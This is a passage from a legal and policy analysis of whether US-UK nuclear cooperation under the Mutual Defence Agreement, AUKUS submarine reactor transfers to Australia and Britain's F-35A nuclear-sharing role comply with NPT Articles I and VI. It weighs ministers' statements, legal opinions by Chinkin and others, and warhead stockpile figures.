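1. **The MDA does not transfer nuclear weapons or devices.** This is the right answer to the transfer ban, provided that the facts are as Lidington described them. The description was incomplete, however. Lidington said that Britain received some technological know-how and "non-lethal elements, such as propulsion systems". The MDA also provides for parts of nuclear warheads and for material to put in them. "Non-lethal" is not a category in the NPT, and it is an odd word for a component whose only purpose is to make a warhead work. Such a component is outside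 the transfer ban because it cannot cause a nuclear explosion by itself.

2. **Article V of the MDA rules out transferring nuclear weapons.** This shows that the agreement does not authorise a breach. It cannot show that no breach has occurred. Singh and Chinkin also point out that Article V mentions only atomic weapons, while the NPT covers "other nuclear explosive devices" too. The difference is small in practice. Shaker explains that the negotiators added those words to cover explosives for peaceful projects such as digging canals, and the MDA's definition of an atomic weapon already includes prototypes and test devices. Neither government has an obvious reason to send the other a canal-digging explosive under a defence agreement.

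3. **Article I refers "in particular" to transfers to non-nuclear-weapon states.** This is true of the assistance ban but not of the transfer ban, which covers "any recipient whatsoever". Shaker states explicitly that the transfer ban applies between nuclear-weapon states. If Lidington's point were a complete defence, the United States could send Britain finished warheads. Lidington avoided this result by adding that the MDA deals with "things other than nuclear weapons", but that is the first reason again.

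These answers contain the parts of a sound defence. Sending the items does not breach the transfer ban because they are not nuclear weapons, and helping Britain does not breach the assistance ban because it is a nuclear-weapon state. Both points are necessary because each applies to only one ban. Hoon made only the first point, and Lidington made both without saying which ban each applied to.

Neither minister published any legal analysis. The British American Security Information Council's article *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement* (2014) reasonably called on both governments to publish separate legal opinions before that year's renewal. On Article I, at least, such opinions would probably have made the governments' case look stronger than their ministers did.

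### A weapon supplied in parts

Critics sometimes overlook the difference between the two bans. BASIC's *What's behind the deepening US-UK nuclear weapon cooperation?* argues that Article I has generally been understood elsewhere to prohibit transfers of warhead designs, materials and components, which is "exactly what happens under the MDA". But those transfers fall under the assistance ban, which applies only when the recipient is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Britain is not one. The article also cites Peter Burt of the Nuclear Information Service, who suggested that Britain and the United States would demand the toughest sanctions if Iran and North Korea signed a similar agreement. They probably would, but Iran has promised under the NPT not to make nuclear weapons or seek help in making them, and Britain has made no such promise. Burt's comparison shows that the treaty is unequal, but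 it doesn't show that the MDA breaches it.

The critics have a better argument in the word "indirectly". To build a warhead, a country needs a design, non-nuclear parts, nuclear material, and people who can shape the material and assemble the weapon. The MDA lets the United States supply the design information, the parts and the material. If the transfer ban covered only finished warheads, the United States could send everything that goes into one in separate crates, and Britain could assemble it on arrival. A ban so easy to evade would be almost worthless. Since the Vienna Convention requires governments to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its purpose, a weapon sent piece by piece should count as an indirect transfer.

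BASIC said in 2014 that transfers of highly enriched uranium, plutonium and tritium raised legitimate questions because of the word "indirectly" in Article I. The apparent similarity of the two countries' warheads adds to the suspicion. BASIC reports that Britain's Trident warhead is thought to be very close in design to the American W76, and that some references say the W76 was "anglicised" at Aldermaston.

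The drafting record gives this argument some support. At the January 1967 meeting George Bunn, the general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that the word "indirectly" gave reassurance against far-fetched schemes for evading the treaty, such as a government leaving a weapon in an unguarded house for someone else to take. Meeker added that "indirectly" and "any recipient whatsoever" together meant no transfer "in any form whatsoever". Sending a complete warhead as a kit of parts ready to assemble looks like the kind of evasion Bunn described, and would probably breach the transfer ban.

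But Meeker also said that "indirectly" did not enlarge the meaning of "transfer". On his account, the word was mainly meant to stop a state from passing a weapon through an intermediary. Gerard Smith, the agency's director, gave the Senate a similar explanation in 1969. Switzerland offered a broader definition in November 1967, which included technical assistance for military purposes as well as arms and explosives. Critics could cite this definition, but it still concerned supplies that travelled through a third country, whereas the two governments deal with each other directly under the MDA.

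The structure of Article I also counts against reading "indirectly" to cover any important contribution to a weapon. On that reading, the transfer ban would already prohibit the United States from helping Britain make a weapon, and the negotiators would have had no reason to limit the assistance ban to non-nuclear-weapon states. "Indirectly" can still reasonably cover a disguised transfer of a whole weapon.

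The NPT does not define how much a supplier can send before its help becomes a disguised transfer. One sensible test is whether the recipient still has to make the nuclear parts of the weapon itself. Shaping plutonium or uranium into working weapon parts takes specialised facilities and skills, so a country that does this is manufacturing a weapon and not just assembling one. A shipment of finished nuclear parts, together with everything else in the warhead, would fail the test.

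The MDA passes this test on paper. The parts the United States supplies must not contain special nuclear material, and Shaker describes the nuclear material it supplies as unfabricated. Britain then makes its warheads at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Critics would have a much stronger case if they found that the United States had sent finished nuclear parts, or sets of parts that needed only assembly. The published figures neither show nor rule out such transfers, because the Ministry of Defence has not said what the 955 items from America were.

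Without such evidence, the remaining objection is to the treaty itself. Shaker complained that the NPT contributes to "vertical proliferation", the growth and improvement of existing arsenals, by allowing nuclear-weapon states to help one another, and thought that banning this help would have been a first step towards stricter limits. Singh and Chinkin conceded that the MDA probably does not breach Article I and looked to Article VI for a limit on it instead.

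## Judging two harder cases: submarines for Australia and US bombs for British aircraft

The Article I defence of the MDA is that the items are not nuclear weapons and that Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. Two newer arrangements each meet only one of these conditions. Under AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, Australia will receive submarine reactors and their fuel, although it is a non-nuclear-weapon state. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy aircraft able to carry American B61-12 bombs, which are complete nuclear weapons.

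### Submarine reactors for Australia

Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) sets out the legal basis. A 2022 agreement let Australia, Britain and the United States share only information. Its successor, which entered into force on 17 January 2025 and runs until 2075, also covers naval reactors, spare parts and fuel, but allows fuel to be transferred only inside "complete, welded power units". The United States has a similar arrangement only with Britain, under the MDA, and officials have said that AUKUS depends on the MDA.

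The assistance ban applies to everything Britain and the United States send to Australia, but it prohibits only help towards a nuclear explosive device. A submarine reactor releases its energy slowly to drive the vessel and cannot work as a bomb, so supplying one is not in itself a breach.

The partners restated this position in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a speech by the British diplomat Sonia Farrey to the board that oversees the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). She said that the NPT permits the transfer of nuclear material at any level of enrichment if the transfer is not for nuclear weapons and meets the relevant safeguards obligations. She added that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion.

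The best evidence for this is in the safeguards system. IAEA inspections cover nuclear material in "peaceful" activities, which exclude warships, and non-nuclear-weapon states have given up only nuclear explosives, so military reactors are covered by neither the inspections nor the ban. Governments addressed this gap in the early 1970s with Article 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which Australia's agreement follows. The agency's director general explained in a statement (IAEA, 2023) that Article 14 lets Australia use nuclear material for submarine propulsion if it first makes an arrangement with the agency. Governments would hardly have written such a clause if they had thought that the NPT prohibited nuclear submarines. The clause is weaker evidence on transfers, because it deals with how a country uses its material, not who supplied it.

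### The risk of diversion

Britain may put American uranium into warheads without breaching Article I, but Australia may not do the same. The argument that AUKUS complies with the treaty therefore depends on what Australia does with the fuel for as long as it has it.

The fuel makes this a serious matter because a country that diverted weapons-grade fuel could skip enrichment, usually one of the hardest steps in making a bomb. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (February 2026), the nuclear policy specialist Tariq Rauf wrote that the naval programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea would exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. According to Rauf, the programmes involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, and the weapons-grade part is enriched to between 93 and 97.3 per cent.

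The welded units guard against this risk by making the uranium hard to remove. Australia would have to cut open a reactor, take out the fuel and separate the uranium chemically. It would lose the use of a submarine, and the work would be hard to hide. But a sealed reactor also prevents inspectors from measuring the fuel inside, and they cannot visit a submarine on patrol. They would have to rely largely on checking that each unit was present and intact when the submarine was in port.

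According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement of this kind to prohibit the recipient from using what it receives in any nuclear explosive device. The agreement must also give the United States the right to demand everything back if the recipient sets off such a device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. This right would give Australia a reason not to cheat, but it would do little to help detect cheating, which is the IAEA's job.

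The IAEA and Australia have not yet agreed how to do that job. In June, *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), a statement to the board on behalf of all three partners, described the talks as "ongoing". The two sides were still discussing basic matters, such as the boundaries of the area within which inspectors would account for nuclear material. The partners promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. Inspectors have already visited sites connected with the programme and taken environmental samples. But in September 2026 Farrey still described the Article 14 arrangement as yet to come, so nobody outside the talks can yet judge whether it will let the IAEA confirm those things.

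### What China and other critics object to

China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the IAEA board's agenda, under a title that refers to the "transfer of the nuclear materials". In Farrey's reply, which gives only one side of the disagreement, the partners rejected suggestions that they were breaking their obligations and that the arrangement might bypass the board. They also objected to what they called political interference in talks that the agency's statute lets it hold directly and confidentially with a member state.

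Article I does not mention enrichment, so it gives little support to an objection based on how enriched the submarine fuel is. Its ban on assistance allows highly enriched uranium for a submarine but not low-enriched uranium for a bomb programme. Enrichment matters much more to safeguards, because it affects how quickly a country could turn diverted fuel into a weapon.

The objection to the procedure is stronger, since the terms Australia gets will affect other countries. InDepthNews, a news site, published a critic's argument that the arrangements for Australia and Brazil would set a precedent for every later non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted nuclear submarines, possibly including Japan and South Korea. The critic calls them arrangements for the "non-application of safeguards", which is the model agreement's own heading for Article 14. The partners speak of a "robust package" of safeguards.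 Both descriptions could be accurate if the IAEA suspends its ordinary inspections and gets good substitutes for them.

Farrey said the finished arrangement would go to the board "for appropriate action". This rules out bypassing the board altogether, but leaves open whether members would vote on the terms or only take note of them.

South Korea has already followed. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that the government unveiled its submarine project in May 2026 and has American consent to use uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. The government hopes to launch the first vessel in the mid-2030s. This fuel would need further enrichment to be of much use in a weapon, so the South Korean plan carries a smaller direct risk than the Australian one. The IAEA's board had separate agenda items on naval propulsion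 in Australia, Brazil and South Korea on 18 November 2026, according to *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026) from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

On the present evidence, AUKUS does not breach Article I. The critics have a good case that it weakens the safeguards system, but Article I's ban on assistance does not prohibit every transfer that makes proliferation more conceivable. The ban would apply if the reactors were a pretext for helping Australia get a bomb, but no critic cited here has produced evidence of that.

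### American bombs on British aircraft

On 24 June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A fighters and join NATO's dual-capable aircraft mission, in which allies provide aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs as well as conventional ones. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had given up its last nuclear bomb, the WE177, in 1998.

Buying the aircraft raises no problem under Article I on the American definition, because an aircraft is a delivery vehicle. The B61-12 is a bomb, so the United States would breach the transfer ban if it gave one to the RAF, even though Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. The ban on receiving nuclear weapons would not apply to Britain, because it binds only non-nuclear-weapon states. Most of the public argument has nevertheless been about Britain rather than the United States.

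Officially, the United States does not hand the bombs over. In *F-35 Aircraft*, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) told Parliament that they are American weapons and that the United States "retains control and custody over them". NATO's supreme commander in Europe would direct a mission once the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group had authorised it, and the British prime minister could always decide that Britain would not take part.

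This is a good answer in peacetime. American bombs in an American-guarded store have not been transferred, even if the store is in Britain. The prime minister's veto does not amount to control.

In a war, though, American personnel would have to load a bomb onto a British aircraft, and a British pilot would fly away with it. The United States dealt with this problem in 1967, before the NPT existed. It told West Germany, in answers it later gave to the Senate, that deploying American weapons on allied territory involved no transfer of the weapons or control over them unless there was a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling". On this view, the United States would hand over the bombs only after the ban had ceased to apply.

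The treaty's history supports this argument better than its text and purpose do. The Soviet Union did not contradict the answers, and governments that joined the treaty later could have known what the United States meant. But the text has no exception for war. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a procedure that would be largely pointless if the treaty lapsed automatically in the worst emergency. The preamble gives the danger of nuclear war as a reason for the treaty, and a ban on transferring nuclear weapons that ended when somebody was about to use them would fit poorly with that purpose.

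The United States could argue instead that it would keep control even in wartime, because no ally could use a bomb without American approval. This would address only the ban on transferring control. A bomb under a British aircraft might still count as a transferred weapon, even if the United States had authorised every step.

In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, the legal scholar Anna Hood (2026) examined the wording of Articles I and II, the drafting history and the parties' later agreements and practice, and found deep ambiguity about whether the treaty permits nuclear sharing. Hood thinks Article VI is a better basis for a challenge. That seems right, because the custody argument is strong while the bombs stay in their vaults, and a government is unlikely to get a ruling on the wartime argument before a war.

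### The Chinkin–Arimatsu opinion

The main legal argument against the F-35A purchase relies on Article VI, not Article I. In September 2025 Chinkin and Arimatsu advised the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), in *Legality Under International Law of the United Kingdom’s Purchase of US F35A*, that the British announcement breached Article VI. Christine Chinkin had also co-written the 2004 opinion on the MDA.

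Chinkin and Arimatsu point out that Britain had presented the withdrawal of its air-dropped bombs to other governments as a step towards disarmament, and that as recently as March 2025 it described itself as the only nuclear-weapon state with a single delivery system. At the 2000 Review Conference, the parties had agreed that disarmament steps should be irreversible and that nuclear weapons should have a "diminishing role" in security policies. Chinkin and Arimatsu argue that giving the RAF a nuclear role again contradicts both commitments. They conclude that Britain is in breach because good faith also rules out steps away from the goal of the negotiations, and Britain has not pursued such negotiations in more than fifty years.

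In October 2025 an MP asked what the new nuclear role would mean for Britain's commitment to nuclear disarmament. Pollard (2025), in *Air Force*, replied that the bombs would remain under American custody and control, "in full compliance" with the NPT, and that Britain was committed to the long-term goal of a world without nuclear weapons. American custody is relevant to whether a transfer has taken place, but it does not explain why adding a nuclear role is consistent with a duty to work towards disarmament. CND had a point when it accused the minister, in *Minister is splitting hairs to avoid scrutiny of nuclear weapons expansion*, of relying on a fine distinction.

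US custody of the bombs weakens one part of the opinion. Chinkin and Arimatsu predict an increase in Britain's "arsenal of nuclear weapons", but bombs that belong to the United States would not add to the British stockpile. In March 2026 another defence minister, Lord Coaker, told Parliament that the purchase was "not a decision to acquire a second sovereign delivery system" (Coaker, 2026, *Armed Forces*). This does not affect the argument about Britain's reversal, which concerns the RAF's role and not who owns the bombs.

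### The state of the programme

The opinion also assumes that Britain chose the F-35A "precisely because" it can carry nuclear weapons. Air Vice-Marshal Jim Beck of the RAF later disputed this, saying in July 2026 that the air force had bought the aircraft for its training unit and that returning to a nuclear role was a separate matter (Newdick 2026, *UK “Did Not Buy” F-35A For Nuclear Role*). But that same month Janes quoted Beck describing a plan to acquire the twelve aircraft "for a nuclear dual capable aircraft role". The original announcement called the purchase the biggest strengthening of Britain's nuclear posture in a generation, so Chinkin and Arimatsu's assumption was reasonable when they made it.

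Either way, the nuclear role is years off. Britain expects the first aircraft in the early 2030s and all twelve by 2033. They will be based at RAF Marham in eastern England, where the Cold War bomb vaults may no longer be usable. Newdick suggests the aircraft might have to use the American-run base at nearby Lakenheath. Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* reports that Britain is still working out how many aircraft the mission needs and how to refuel them. No British F-35A has received an American bomb, so any breach of the transfer ban would come later.

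### How much depends on the recipient and the item

The table compares what keeps each arrangement within Article I.

| Arrangement | Item | Recipient | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | Weapon parts, nuclear material and design information | Britain | The items are not complete weapons, and Britain is a nuclear-weapon state |
| AUKUS | Reactors with fuel sealed inside | Australia | Nobody uses the fuel to make a weapon |
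| F-35A purchase | B61-12 bombs | Britain | The United States keeps the bombs and control over them |

The recipient's status under the treaty can decide whether a transfer of anything short of a complete weapon is allowed. Australia can receive highly enriched uranium only for non-weapons use, and it needs an arrangement with inspectors that Britain does not.

Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state makes no difference to the transfer of a complete weapon. The United States has to keep custody of a B61-12 meant for a British aircraft, just as it would for a German one. The dispute is about what counts as a transfer.

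## Judging the transfers against Article VI

Article VI does not mention transfers, so sending Britain warhead parts cannot breach it directly, as sending a warhead would breach Article I. Critics must instead argue that such help shows a lack of good faith about disarmament. This argument has become stronger since 2021, when Britain raised the limit on its warheads. But it rests mostly on Britain's own nuclear policy, which could continue without the MDA.

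### A duty to try or a duty to succeed

Lawyers disagree about whether a state meets its duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith" by making a genuine attempt (an obligation of conduct) or only by reaching an agreement (an obligation of result). All five nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years after the treaty entered into force, so they would find it much harder to show compliance under the second reading.

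The best authority for the second reading is a 1996 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Singh and Chinkin (2005), in *The Maintenance and Possible Replacement of the Trident Nuclear Missile System*, describe how the judges split and the president's casting vote decided that the court could not say definitively whether a state could lawfully use the weapons when its survival was at stake. But the judges unanimously declared that states must negotiate on disarmament in good faith and bring the talks "to a conclusion", reasoning that this went beyond a "mere" obligation of conduct.

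Christopher Ford, who has worked on weapons of mass destruction for the US government, rejects this reading. In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), he points out that advisory opinions do not bind states and that nobody had asked the court what Article VI meant. His main argument is that the drafters, who wrote firm commitments in Articles I and II, could easily have written "conclude" in Article VI if they had meant it, but chose "pursue", which allows for failure. He also argues that the preamble provides for states to eliminate their nuclear weapons under a treaty on general disarmament, not before one.

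The drafting history supports the same reading. India and Egypt tried and failed to make the treaty require actual disarmament steps. In 1967 Mexico proposed an article committing the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards several specific objectives. The final text kept that phrase but left out the objectives. The American negotiator Gerard Smith said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

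Ford also objects on practical grounds that no state can conclude a negotiation alone, so an obligation of result would put a willing state in breach if its rivals refused to talk. It would also put almost every party in breach, since Article VI binds all of them and few have done anything about general disarmament.

Ford's argument is stronger on the text and its history, although the same article defends the American record as excellent, so it is not a disinterested study. The court's unanimity still carries some weight. Singh and Chinkin cite the legal scholar Richard Falk, who thought the judges had gone out of their way to make an unnecessary statement, and that nuclear and non-nuclear states seemed to agree on it.

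Critics of Britain can make their case without the court's stricter reading, however, because both sides agree that it matters whether Britain is really trying to negotiate. Ford accepts that a state which makes no good-faith effort to negotiate is in breach, and that outsiders may have to infer bad faith from circumstantial evidence, because no government would admit to it. The court has taken a similar approach to other duties to negotiate. CND's *Legality Under International Law of the United Kingdom’s Nuclear Policy*, a 2021 opinion written for the campaign by Chinkin and Arimatsu, summarises those cases. A state must make a genuine attempt and pursue talks as far as possible, but a long failure to agree does not by itself prove bad faith.

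Other scholars place less weight on the wording. Graham (2008), in *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI*, agreed that many of Ford's arguments were sound if one read the article like a contract, but preferred to read it politically, as part of the treaty's central bargain. Daniel Joyner turned the bargain into a legal argument in a 2011 book. According to a critical review from the Arms Control Association, an American policy group, Joyner holds that non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament are three equal purposes of the treaty. Ford (2011), in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, called this the best legal case yet for such views, but thought it wrong on the key issues. The bargain explains why non-nuclear-weapon states care so much about Article VI, but it does not change the duty to pursue negotiations into a duty to conclude them.

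### The disarmament steps of 2000

At the 2000 Review Conference the parties agreed by consensus on thirteen "practical steps" to implement Article VI. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They also agreed to make further unilateral cuts, be more open about their capabilities and reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies.

Singh and Chinkin concede that a conference declaration does not amend the treaty and is not formally binding, but argue that it is an authoritative guide to what Article VI means, because the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties. Ford replies that the conference could have adopted an agreed interpretation but did not. On this view, the steps are a political statement of what seemed sensible at the time, and a state that ignores them does not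 breach the treaty, although following them is evidence of good faith.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took a position in 2018 that partly supports each side. The 2021 opinion quotes its conclusion that a conference decision "may embody" an agreement on how to interpret a treaty, and its comment that such decisions often offer "a non-exclusive range of practical options" for carrying the treaty out. If the steps are options, a state can comply with Article VI by other means.

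Acting against a step is harder to excuse than failing to take it. In 2005 Singh and Chinkin borrowed a test from human rights law, under which a state that has promised progress must fully justify any deliberate move backwards. The analogy is loose, but it suits Britain's position because British governments have not disowned the steps. The government's 2021 *National Report of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* recognises the continuing validity of the commitments made in 2000 and 2010.

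### The Singh–Chinkin opinion of 2004

The British American Security Information Council, the Acronym Institute and Peacerights asked Singh and Chinkin whether Britain would breach the NPT by renewing the MDA. The two lawyers answered on 20 July 2004, five months before part of the agreement was due to lapse.

1. A state breaches a treaty when its conduct does not conform to what the treaty requires. They treated the renewal as a new treaty, so Britain had to answer for it under the NPT.

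2. Article I probably gives critics no case.

3. Article VI was an essential part of the deal that persuaded other countries to give up nuclear weapons. The 1996 advisory opinion and the 2000 conference both confirmed its importance.

4. The MDA works in the other direction. Its stated purposes include improving Britain's "state of training and operational readiness" and its capability to design, develop and fabricate atomic weapons. Singh and Chinkin took these phrases to imply that Britain would continue and even enhance its nuclear programme.

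5. The two governments had said much the same. President Bush told Congress that Britain intended "to continue to maintain viable nuclear forces" and that helping it do so was in America's interest. Britain's 2002 defence review described a continuing use for the weapons as a deterrent. The Atomic Weapons Establishment credited American data and technical exchanges with helping Britain bring warheads into service after far fewer tests than other nuclear-weapon states had needed.

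6. It was therefore "strongly arguable" that the renewal was not in accordance with Article VI.

Singh and Chinkin do not explain why they stopped at "strongly arguable". A likely reason is that they did not examine what Britain had done in disarmament talks. They showed that Britain meant to keep its weapons and that the MDA helped it to do so, but a government can intend to keep its weapons until it gets an agreement while genuinely seeking one. They also relied on an advisory opinion and a non-binding conference document, and no court had applied Article VI to a particular state.

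The MDA's language about improving Britain's weapons echoes a condition in the American law of 1958, so it is better evidence of what Congress demanded in the 1950s than of British intentions in 2004. But the governments chose to renew the agreement, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment's account suggests that the language still described its purpose.

Singh and Chinkin also noticed that the only law Bush mentioned complying with was American statute. This proves little, because Bush was writing to Congress under a procedure set by American statute and had no particular reason to discuss the NPT.

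In their second opinion, written for Peacerights in December 2005, the two lawyers went further and concluded that replacing Trident would be a material breach of the NPT, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. They listed the 2004 renewal of the MDA among the signs that Britain intended to replace the system. They accepted that Article VI does not require a state "to disarm as such", but found it hard to see how action that "pre-empts any possibility" of disarmament could be negotiation in good faith.

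That last point assumes too much. A new weapon system makes disarmament harder to agree to, but does not rule it out. In *Ford Responds to David Lowry*, Ford (2010) noted that the United States had eliminated about three-quarters of its Cold War arsenal and that Russia was modernising its forces while reducing them. Modernising is evidence of how long a government expects to keep its weapons, but it does not show that the government would refuse a disarmament deal.

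### How well the replies work

The British government's basic reply is that Article VI does not forbid keeping an arsenal. Its 2021 report to the NPT parties stated that maintaining and renewing the deterrent "at a minimum credible level" was fully consistent with the article. The government is right that a state may keep its weapons while it negotiates, and Singh and Chinkin's own concession supports this, but Article VI still requires the state to negotiate.

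David Lidington addressed that duty in the 2014 debate on the MDA. According to Hansard, he told MPs that Britain had ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests, wanted talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, and chaired a forum in which the five nuclear-weapon states tried to build trust. Pakistan was blocking those talks. Ford had earlier applied the narrow reading to Britain and found no problem. In 2007 and 2008 British ministers called for nuclear-weapon states other than America and Russia to join work on transparency and verification. Ford had heard that the response was poor because Russian and Chinese officials were not interested.

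These efforts probably satisfy an undemanding version of the duty to try. But none of them would have limited the number of British warheads. Lidington argued that America and Russia, with the largest arsenals, had to take the lead. That is a reasonable view of how disarmament would happen, but it lets Britain wait indefinitely. Even Ford left open when Britain had actually pursued disarmament talks since signing the treaty, calling this an "empirical question".

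Lidington also said that Britain was "not using the amendments" to the MDA to upgrade its system. The government can no longer rely on this claim. In October 2024 the defence minister Lord Coaker told the Lords that the government would upgrade the deterrent "for future generations" and that nuclear cooperation with the United States would play a crucial role (Parallel Parliament, *UK-US Co-operation on Using Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence*, 2024).

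In the same speech Coaker gave a newer reply, that the MDA is not "an indefinite commitment to the possession of nuclear weapons". This describes the agreement correctly, because the MDA regulates what the two countries exchange and does not oblige Britain to own any warheads. The reply answers the claim that the MDA legally ties Britain to its weapons. It does not answer the complaint that Britain is failing to pursue negotiations, because a government could keep nuclear weapons for decades through successive decisions without making an indefinite commitment to them.

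### What the warhead numbers show

Lidington's most concrete evidence was that Britain had reduced its nuclear forces "by well over half" since the Cold War. The stockpile had peaked at about 460 warheads in the late 1970s and was due to fall to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. In March 2021 Boris Johnson's government abandoned that target and announced a limit of 260.

The size of this reversal depends on the starting point. Chinkin and Arimatsu described it as an increase in the stockpile from 180 to 260, or more than 40 per cent. But 180 was a target for the mid-2020s, and Britain had probably not reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* concludes that the stockpile never fell below the earlier limit of 225. The new limit was about 16 per cent higher than that. The government insisted that 260 was "a ceiling, not a target"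 and not the current number of warheads. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* still puts the total at about 225.

Official figures for the peak differ too. Lidington said 460, while the 2021 report to the NPT parties gives about 500. The table shows the reduction from each peak.

| Stockpile | Cut from a peak of 460 | Cut from a peak of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 (the abandoned target) | 61% | 64% |
| 225 (the estimated stockpile) | 51% | 55% |
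| 260 (the limit since 2021) | 43% | 48% |

"Well over half" was a fair description of the target but generous for the estimated stockpile. If Britain increased its stockpile to the new limit, the total reduction would be less than half on either figure.

Outsiders might not find out if it did. In 2021 the government also stopped publishing how many warheads were operational and how many warheads and missiles were deployed at sea, arguing that uncertainty would complicate an aggressor's calculations. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of greater openness made in 2000. The passage in the 2021 report that mentions the limit of 225 warheads Britain set in 2010 omits the plan to go down to 180.

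Chinkin and Arimatsu concluded in 2021 that Britain was in breach of Article VI. They relied on the commitment to a diminishing role for nuclear weapons and on Britain's failure to negotiate, as they later did over the F-35A. They noted that the UN Secretary-General's office had also described Britain's decision to raise its warhead cap as contrary to its obligations under the article. That statement carried political weight, but the office has no power to rule on a breach.

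They describe Article VI as requiring states "to undertake effective measures" towards disarmament, but those words come from the preamble, where the parties declare an intention. Article VI itself requires negotiations on effective measures, so a state could raise its limit without automatically breaching the article.

The increase still weakens Britain's case under Article VI. Ministers had offered falling numbers as evidence of good faith, so they cannot treat a rise as irrelevant. The rise also makes the government's appeal to a "minimum" deterrent less informative, because the government raised that minimum when it decided that the world had become more dangerous. But the increase does not prove that Britain would reject a serious proposal for talks.

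### British policy in 2026

Britain's language about Article VI has changed less than its weapons policy. The *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* reaffirms the commitments of 2000 and 2010. In *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, Foreign Office minister Doughty told the 2026 conference that Britain was fully committed to its obligations, "including Article Six". The conference ended without consensus, although British Pugwash (2026) reports that Britain had been ready to support the president's final draft.

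A ministerial statement that February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), promised support for disarmament progress "where conditions allow". Article VI contains no such condition, though the preamble gives the phrase some support by treating lower international tension as a way to make disarmament easier. But a state that cites poor conditions should be able to show what it is doing to improve them.

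The government is also investing in its nuclear deterrent for the long term. *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing* (West, 2025) reported that work on a replacement warhead was under way. A summary from The Times, reposted by nuclear-news in *What’s in Keir Starmer’s defence investment plan?* (2026), puts spending on the deterrent at more than £63 billion over four years, including the new warheads.

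The government's 2025 defence review offered a different justification. According to British Pugwash's *Summary of Meeting, 24 March*, the review called a strong NATO nuclear mission an important tool against proliferation because it assures allies that they do not need their own nuclear weapons. Ford's reading of Article VI is partly compatible with this argument, since Ford thinks a duty to end the arms race includes a duty to prevent new ones. But the argument justifies keeping nuclear weapons as long as allies want protection, and offers no route to negotiated disarmament.

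### A case against the weapons or against the transfers

Most of the evidence in this dispute would be the same if the MDA had never existed, because Britain could have raised its warhead limit, ordered a new warhead and neglected disarmament talks without American help. Chinkin has co-written four opinions that find fault with Britain under Article VI, on the MDA, Trident, the warhead limit and the F-35A. The MDA opinion, the first of the four, is the only one directed at the transfers and the most cautious.

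One way to judge the transfers is to ask what would change if the MDA ended and Britain kept its arsenal without American help. Lidington told MPs that Britain could have provided for itself what it received from America, but at significant extra cost. In the same debate, Labour's John Spellar cited a government estimate of £8 billion to £10 billion for a new warhead alone. If Britain would pay the extra cost, ending the transfers would make its arsenal more expensive without bringing disarmament closer, and the Article VI complaint would be about the arsenal rather than the transfers.

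The transfers matter much more if Britain could not or would not pay to replace them, because they would then be sustaining an arsenal that Britain might otherwise give up. The Atomic Weapons Establishment's remark about needing fewer tests is some evidence that Britain depends on them in this way, particularly as it has not tested a weapon since 1991. Ministers therefore give critics a stronger case when they call the MDA indispensable than when they call it a convenient saving.

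Even then, critics would have to connect the help to a failure to negotiate. Nuclear cooperation can also serve disarmament. In 2017 Britain and the United States joined Norway and Sweden in an exercise at a former nuclear weapon store in England, where they practised checking declarations about warheads, a skill officials would need to verify a disarmament treaty.

Article VI also binds the United States, though Singh and Chinkin were not asked about that. Bush's message is more direct evidence of American policy than of British policy, because it records a decision to help another country stay nuclear-armed. In its defence, the United States would cite the cuts it has negotiated with Russia, a stronger record than anything Britain can offer.

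The strongest evidence against the transfers themselves would be proof that American parts or material had gone into warheads above the old limit of 225. No one can establish this from the public record, because the Ministry of Defence has not disclosed the current size of the stockpile.

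## Judging a renewal: 2004 and 2014

Part of the Mutual Defence Agreement used to have an expiry date, and each time it approached, the two governments signed an amendment to postpone it. Critics focus on these renewals because the governments signed the recent ones long after joining the NPT, and so cannot dismiss them as relics of 1958. The strength of this argument depends on what the amendments renewed, which critics, ministers and a president have all got wrong.

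### What expired and what did not

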